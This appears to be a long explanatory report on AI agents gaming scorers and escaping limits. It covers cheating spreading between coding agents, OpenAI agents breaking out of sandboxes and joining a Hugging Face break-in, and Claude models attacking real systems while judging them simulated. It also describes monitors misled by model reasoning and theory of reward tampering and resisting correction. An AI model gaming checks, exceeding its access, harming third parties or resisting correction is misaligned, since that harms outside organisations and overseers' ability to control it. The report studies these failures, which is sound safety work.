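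Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent of agents in teams during the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence, which said that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who did not read it. The sentence was true, and the agents were still told not to cheat. Many who read it followed the implemented rule it described instead of the intended one.

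Seeing a teammate's success had a stronger effect. Once the team's shared record showed an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, against 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

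Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that a study by Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

The record could have encouraged cheating by showing agents that it was allowed or by showing them how to do it. Changing only the label partly separates these effects. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. So the label matters, but most agents copied the cheat even when told it had failed the audit. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat in 172. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. Seeing the method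 alone had much less effect on agents working by themselves. When they were shown the working code with no author, 12 of 60 cheated, up from four.

Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for signs that it treated the record as permission. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (an explicit statement that cheating was allowed), the activity scored 0.49 with an accepted cheat and 0.35 with the same cheat unlabelled. The margins of error overlap, so this is only mild support.

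Within a conversation, some of the cheating habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. The models' weights never changed, so any carryover came from text the agent could still read.

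To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the system neither accepted nor rejected anything. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the others. On the second problem, nobody cheated in any of 3,055 cases, which suggests that the spread depends a good deal on the problem.

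Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When a teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, and the record had no labels, 20 percent of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent cheated despite the same message. A note in the record beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see.

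The first 14 experiments all used GPT-5.6 Luna and programming problems that the model could not pass without cheating, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. No one has measured how often a first cheat appears among agents doing real work, where most tasks can be solved.

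## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test shared cheats with one another, and this time nobody had planted the first cheat. Their sandboxes were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Within a week, hundreds of the agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

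### What the test measured and what its scorer accepted

The test, which Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced in *ExploitGym* (2026), has 898 tasks based on real security flaws in widely used software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may just crash the program. The agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack that runs code the agent should not be able to run. To prove it has succeeded, the agent submits a flag, a secret string of characters stored where only such an attack should reach it.

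Real programs often have several flaws, though, and an agent may capture the flag through an easier one than the task specified. Wang and colleagues therefore had AI judges read the record of each run and counted a success only if the agent had used the specified flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes.

OpenAI ran its own version of the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its scorer checked the flag but not how the agent obtained it.

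| Version of the rule | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Intended | The agent turns the given flaw into a working attack |
| Published scorer | A correct flag, and judges confirm that the agent used the given flaw |
| OpenAI's scorer | A correct flag |

All 210 of GPT-5.5's flags would have passed under OpenAI's rule, but the agents' instructions were stricter than the scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' runs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that the instructions allowed only the given flaw and warned agents that any other approach would fail.

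### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May. During training, agents that lacked files for their tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July.

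The next day, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

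That statement described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheated results. They also found that about 60 of 100 agents that joined the break-in at its peak were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Most of the agents already had a correct flag, obtained without solving their task. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected a judge to check their method. OpenAI's scorer had no such judge, so an agent could have submitted its flag days earlier and passed. The break-in did not improve any agent's score. It could not lower one either, because the scorer checked only the submitted flag, not what happened on other companies' computers.

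### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's main explanation starts with the tasks themselves. In all its attempts, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

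A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wang and colleagues did not have a known solution for every task, and they warn that some of the flaws may not be usable in an attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, are impossible. That is more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures could be right, because a scorer that checks only the flag would record an impossible task as solved if an agent got in through a different flaw.

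The 93 percent also doesn't prove that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, because agents that are stuck have more time to look around than agents that finish. But the records of individual runs support OpenAI's explanation. The agent that started the main July board had concluded that its flaw could not lead to the flag, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Two of the early episodes in May also began with tasks that could not be done as set. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files but had no internet access to open them, so it tried to break out to reach them. OpenAI had not meant that task to be impossible. Another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

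In Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that a flaw could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, out of the two hours allowed. It had seven successes, compared with its predecessor's 15, so a developer who selects models by their scores has a reason to discourage giving up.

### More time to go out of bounds

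OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task. The company gave them reasoning budgets of different sizes, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some budgets were far larger than any available in its products, and many of the July runs lasted for days. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. OpenAI set the budgets itself, so comparing them is closer to an experiment than comparing solved and unsolved tasks.

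Even a small, constant risk adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance in any hour of trying something out of bounds. The chance that it does so at least once in n hours is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 2 percent for a two-hour run and just over half for a three-day run. The risk in July was probably not constant, because OpenAI found that agents often turned to more extreme methods as they went on.

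OpenAI had seen this problem elsewhere. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. The article appeared on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced its part in the break-in.

### A post that had to show the wrong time

Persistence explains why the agents kept going but not why they turned to the systems around them. OpenAI searched its training records for the origin of this habit and found tasks that had rewarded it.

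In one of them, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site run locally for the exercise. The saved post's "updated" time had to be noon on 22 April 2025. That field normally records when someone last changed the post, and the interface gave the agent no way to set it. The agent explored its environment broadly and found that it could take control of the underlying system. It used that control to set the time and received a positive reward.

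| What the agent does | Time shown on the post | Written goal |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the post normally | When it was saved | Not met |
| Saves it and reports that the time cannot be set | When it was saved | Not met |
| Changes the underlying system | Noon on 22 April 2025 | Met |

In the earlier clock example, an agent could still improve its score honestly by making the program faster. Here, honest work could not meet the goal at all, which affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 with probability p by working as intended and with probability q by probing the system, and training favours whichever earns more reward on average. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, training discourages probing, but if the task is broken, p is 0 and training encourages probing as long as q is above 0.

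An agent that tries the normal tools first can learn to use them when they work and go around them when they don't. This is close to what OpenAI observed, since probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. The company says it tries to repair broken training tasks but has trouble finding every one at the scale of its training runs.

A working task can also reward probing if q is high enough. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, only by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. The agent found a way through the testing interface to the original program, copied it and earned a high reward. Beforehand, it had wondered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

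OpenAI reports that cheating and probing became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model. Serious cases of unauthorised messaging between agents, such as sharing data, rose sharply, although unauthorised messages did not become more frequent overall. The company believes agents carried this behaviour over from exercises in which they were supposed to collaborate.

These trends fit the explanation but don't establish it. OpenAI has not described a comparison model trained without the faulty rewards, so we don't know how such a model would have behaved in July. The experiment by Denison and colleagues did include a comparison model. Rewards for mild gaming led to a small amount of tampering, while the comparison model never tampered. Willison (2026), a software developer, suspected before OpenAI's report came out that training was central to what had gone wrong.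 The report partly supports this. The message boards and internet access first appeared in training, but the July break-in happened during an evaluation.

### How unusual the circumstances were

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

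The messages changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this would be unauthorised. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Wijk and colleagues found 533 agents active on the board at the time. More than 90 percent of them joined the attack, though a few agents refused. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

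The combination is harder to see as rare because all three elements were already present in May, and when OpenAI erased the first message board, agents built another within two days of the test resuming. The July incident differed mainly in the scale of the harm. Wijk and colleagues could not settle whether it belonged to a wider pattern, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

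Some outside critics blame the test environment. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, security executives describe preventable human mistakes, both here and with the Claude models that attacked real systems in tests described as simulations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company failed to act on those signs. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

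Others think this excuses the models too much. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the agents violated both the letter and the spirit of their instructions, since the public ExploitGym prompts restrict the target as well as the method. The independent investigation supports this view, at least on the method. It also counts against the idea that the agents were merely following a badly worded order, because the designers had stated the intended rule and the agents worked to get round it.

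*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI treats a deep problem as "mostly prosaic" and quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The second complaint applies only to the technical report, because the article OpenAI published alongside it quotes that reasoning at length. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model* raises the more difficult point that turning off safeguards for a test can explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why so many of them were inclined to attack.

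The two groups of critics describe different failures, and fixing one would not fix the other. Better isolation could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but an agent stuck on an impossible task would still have earned no reward for stopping.

### The effect of production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then compared the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. The product instructions tell a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With them, the rate of break-ins could fall by more than 99 percent.

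OpenAI calls this result preliminary and gives only the relative change. If the same reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. This estimate is rough because agents recruited one another. Fewer attackers might have recruited far fewer followers, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

The result seems to conflict with METR's experiment on o3, in which telling the model not to cheat had almost no effect. But METR changed only the instructions and looked for any plan to cheat, while OpenAI also changed the software around the model and counted only break-ins outside the task. An agent that left other companies alone but submitted a flag it had not earned would look well behaved by OpenAI's measure. The agents in July had also ignored an instruction about which flaw to use. A general instruction about harm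 may therefore work where a rule about method does not, though OpenAI's comparison can't separate the two.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now runs high-risk tests in stricter isolation, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet.

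The company also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, which had not covered the July evaluations. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

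To address the motive, OpenAI is also expanding its use of scorers that judge how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. They reward an agent for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the simplified model above, let s be the reward for stopping. On a broken task, stopping is better than probing when s is greater than q, so if q = 0.1, a reward of 0.2 would be enough.

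But if an agent can also collect s on a task that works, it scores higher on average by giving up whenever s is greater than p. With the same reward of 0.2, it would abandon every task that it had less than a one-in-five chance of solving, including the hard ones that the test is meant to measure agents on. The scorer therefore needs a list of the broken tasks. Nobody has a full list for ExploitGym, and a better model may be able to solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks.

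## Claude models that attacked real systems in tests described as simulations

OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. It found four incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but internet access was already open, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox.

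All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises. In each, the player gets a fictional scenario, such as a job at a made-up company, and has to break into another machine and retrieve a flag like the ones in ExploitGym. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercises as open-ended, with no prescribed method.

The designers wanted the models to attack only the fictional machines, but no prompt listed which systems were in scope. They relied on the network to enforce the limit. In a sealed network, a model can reach only machines that belong to the exercise, so it can safely treat anything it reaches as a permitted target. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the network connected to the internet. A model that still reasoned this way could mistake any company's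 computers for part of the exercise.

### The four incidents

Each run involved a single model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | Harm | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's details | Tried to abort eight times, but the command did not work |
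| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user records in bulk and deleted an account | No, it lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and got into a security company's database | No, its session timed out |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | Yes, after recognising a real company |

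In three of the incidents, the model left the exercise after the intended route had failed. Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target. The test environment had shut down the research model's target after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional company without finding the flag before it came across a real company with nearly the same name.

Mythos 5 chose its plan early, after reading a document inside the fictional scenario. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing the software was the intended solution. If it was, the plan would have been fine on a simulated software registry, and the only thing wrong was that the model used the real one.

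### Searching the transcripts

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and searched 141,006 test runs. It found three of the incidents by the next day. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, and found the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

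A model that reviews another model's actions can be misled by that model's written reasoning. Anthropic found this when it tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but four known incidents are too few to show how many such cases it would miss.

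### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In its July account, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) Anthropic had told the models there was no internet, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence that the target was real. The company was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew were involved, had stopped by itself. It cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

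By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named two problems with the models as well. The full assessment, which followed on 9 September, calls the first biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

The facts of the three incidents had hardly changed, but Anthropic now gave less weight to the models' own explanations. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July the company took this as a report of what the model believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In July it had judged the impact of the Opus 4.7 incident to be the most serious, but in September it was most worried about Mythos 5.

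### How Mythos 5 handled the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted the protections on the software registry and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real and unacceptable attack, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to the July account, the model didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities, and it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign of staging, though the organisations and the date were both genuine.

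Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, to find out whether the model could have read the evidence correctly. These copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. The model had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time during the incident.

Part of that gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access and so had less reason to assume they were in a simulation. A better test is whether the model acts differently when the evidence changes. Anthropic ran this test by resampling. It took the transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, let the model continue many times and counted how often it went ahead.

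| Model | What Anthropic added | Reruns that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A flat statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Nothing | 69% |
| | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
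| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead just as often. So its stated belief did not determine whether it continued, at least until the evidence left no room for doubt. Even after the flat statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

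A simple calculation shows why waiting for certainty is reckless. Suppose solving the exercise is worth g, attacking a real system does harm h, and p is the probability that the system is real. Going ahead makes sense only if

g > p × h, or equivalently p < g/h.

If the harm is 100 times as large as the benefit, the model should stop unless p, the probability that the environment is real, is below 1 percent. When the researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 for this probability, it answered 5 percent. They asked why it was proceeding anyway. Without new evidence, it called the figure "a lazy hedge", lowered it to 1 to 2 percent or less, and defended carrying on. In 56 percent of the cases where the model admitted some risk and faced this follow-up question, it switched to saying the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in 7 percent of them.

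Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the software, about 1,300 actions later, the figure was near zero. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27 percent, against 13 percent otherwise).

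Momentum partly explains this behavior. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40 percent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 privately knew that the environment was real. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that it was real. These translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

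### A question of permission, and a lucky stop

Opus 4.7's justification was different. 89 percent of its answers stated that the company was real, but 75 percent also stated that the model was authorised to be there, usually on the assumption that the company had some arrangement with the organisers. More evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, while a notice refusing access reduced the share of reruns with scanning, changes to data or attempts to get past a login from about 21 to 2 percent. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model's answer was always that nobody had. Its output had raised that question in only 1.5 percent of reruns.

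The research model at least spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies judged 66 percent of the same evidence to be real, compared with 31 percent in the original run, so the research model was also biased, though less than Mythos 5. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted the bias when asked.

The model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it turned out to be unreliable. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But a model that has decided to continue once may well continue again for the same reason, in which case it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know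 which is closer to the truth.

The model was much more willing to stop when Anthropic added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. In every rerun with that instruction, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This supports OpenAI's explanation for its own agents' behaviour, that impossible tasks push a persistent model to look outside its environment. In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model had tried to give up but couldn't. Anthropic has studied that incident less closely, but the model never described its surroundings as simulated, so this kind of failure doesn't require a false belief in a simulation.

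### Newer models in a replica of the test

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built a capture-the-flag test on a simulated internet. The only solution was outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with a sandbox escape attempt, in a separate test |
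|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column, but the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the second, which covers ordinary coding tasks that a model can't finish without probing its sandbox. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

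The replica results are also hard to interpret because, in every run with severe harm, the model had said, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. A model that attacks people because it has correctly concluded they are imaginary may never attack real ones. The July incidents count against relying on that, because Mythos 5 attacked real systems while giving the same reason. The replica runs are evidence of a model's willingness to act on the belief that its surroundings are fake, but much weaker evidence of how often it would form that belief wrongly.

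### Where the belief may come from

Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. Many training tasks really are simulations, so an unsure model has some reason to guess that it is in one. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by correctly noting that the website or application was fake. This became less common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not generally encourage it.

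Anthropic's decision to remove deliberately impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training probably did contribute. The company had trained one version with these tasks, which gave reward only for accepting failure, and a second without them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the second version more usable, and its results on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

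### The UK tests, where internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026. The runs used seven models, and internet access was deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

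These agents had not been told anything false about the internet. But AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope of the task. Other agents misbehaved even though they had all the instructions they needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as an alignment failure even when the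 model says it is in a simulation.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

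That awareness could make a model more or less likely to attack. A model that thinks "this is a test of my hacking, and nothing here is real" may attack more freely, as Mythos 5 did, while one that thinks "this is a test of whether I behave" may hold back. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the share of audit transcripts in which such awareness shaped a Claude model's choices rose from 32 percent for Opus 5 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic says little about how it changed their behaviour. Until someone measures this effect, the lower rates in the replica are hard to interpret.

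Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's tests were connected by mistake, and AISI's were connected on purpose. In his view, their shared failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

### Telling a model to escape

In an April 2026 test, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox. Because escaping was the assigned task, an escape would show what the model could do, but not whether it respects limits. The model could misbehave only in how it got out or what it did afterwards.

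Anthropic now recommends that, as a safety check before a cybersecurity test, its partners ask the model to try to break out of the sandbox. They should supervise the attempt closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Partners should also confirm that the exercise has a solution.

The company has also changed how it words its prompts, which should now list what is in scope and give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas a claim becomes false, and a model that detects this may start to treat everything else it has been told as unreliable. But Mythos 5 often overrode a reminder about scope within three turns, and in the replica, where the scope was stated,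 it took severely harmful actions in four runs out of five.

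## Designs that remove the motive to edit the reward function

Sealed networks, monitors and clearer instructions do not change an agent's incentives. If editing the reward function yields more reward than doing the task, training still favours an agent that finds a way to edit it. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the agent would gain nothing from the edit, even if it could easily make it. Most of this work is theory and small simulations, and much of it predates language models that can run commands.

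### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in their grid world of rocks and diamonds. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks around the grid, and at every time step it receives a reward for what lies in a goal area:

reward = diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area + rock parameter × rocks in the goal area.

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The software starts with the two values swapped. If the agent walks over the square where the user stands, the user corrects both. But two other squares each flip the sign of one parameter when the agent steps on them.

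| In the goal area | Reward with starting parameters | Intended reward | Reward with both parameters at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Everything | 1 | −1 | 3 |

An agent gets the highest reward in the table, 3 per step, by setting both parameters to +1 and delivering everything. The intended reward for that delivery is −1, because it includes two rocks and only one diamond.

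An optimal standard agent does this with a single flip. If it has avoided the user, it flips the diamond parameter. If the user has just corrected it, it flips the rock parameter back, which undoes the correction.

The motive can extend further in a larger world, where people could switch the agent off or undo the edit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an agent maximising all its future reward also gains by stopping them. If it expected them to try, it would do better to behave well until they no longer could. This assumes a very capable agent that really maximises reward, which is a stronger assumption than that training rewarded some cheating.

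### Tracing the motive with a diagram

To find out where the motive comes from, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram has a node for each of the agent's decisions, each reward and everything else that matters, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first can affect the second. In the grid world, two routes lead from an action to a later reward:

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

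action → parameters → reward

The designers want the agent to earn reward by moving things, but in the diagram it can also earn reward by changing the reward function's parameters. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to one of its rewards. A design that cuts every such path through the parameters removes the motive to change them.

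If an item can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing that item only by making it more informative, as when someone turns on a light to read a map.

A diagram can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every situation, the arrow from its parameters would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by changing them. When a diagram rules out a motive and its arrows are right, the result holds however capable the agent is.

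### Judging the future by the current reward function

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine evaluates a change to its goal by the goal it has now, and the same idea works for agents that plan without proofs. When a standard agent makes a plan at step k, it adds up

reward(state at step t, parameters at step t)

over all later steps t. A current-reward-function agent adds up

reward(state at step t, parameters at step k)

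instead. It can still flip a parameter, but the flip no longer raises the value of its plan, because it evaluates the whole plan with the old parameters.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies this idea with an agent whose every action both affects the world and chooses the agent's next policy or utility function. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the results, self-modification is harmless when the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. A "hedonistic" agent, which uses whatever function it will have by then, is dangerous because it gains by adopting one that is easy to satisfy. An "ignorant" agent overlooks how a modification would change its later behaviour, so it may modify itself out of indifference. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had shown that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will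 not change its utility function.

However, a current-reward-function agent may reverse its earlier actions when the parameters of its reward function change. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, who changes the parameters, and then drag the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for such reversals when planning from agents that don't.

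An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function starts out valuing rocks. Its current function gives 2 per step for delivering both rocks and −1 per step for delivering the diamond. If it visits the user, its later self will deliver the diamond, which would lower its reward by 3 per step under the current function, so it avoids the user. It also stays off the parameter squares and delivers the rocks. This design removes the motive to tamper but gives the agent a motive to resist correction, even though the goal it protects is a mistake.

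An agent that ignores future reversals plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. It also sets out to fetch the rocks, but the shortest path crosses the user's square, and the agent has no reason to take a detour. The user corrects the parameters, and from then on the agent goes for the diamond.

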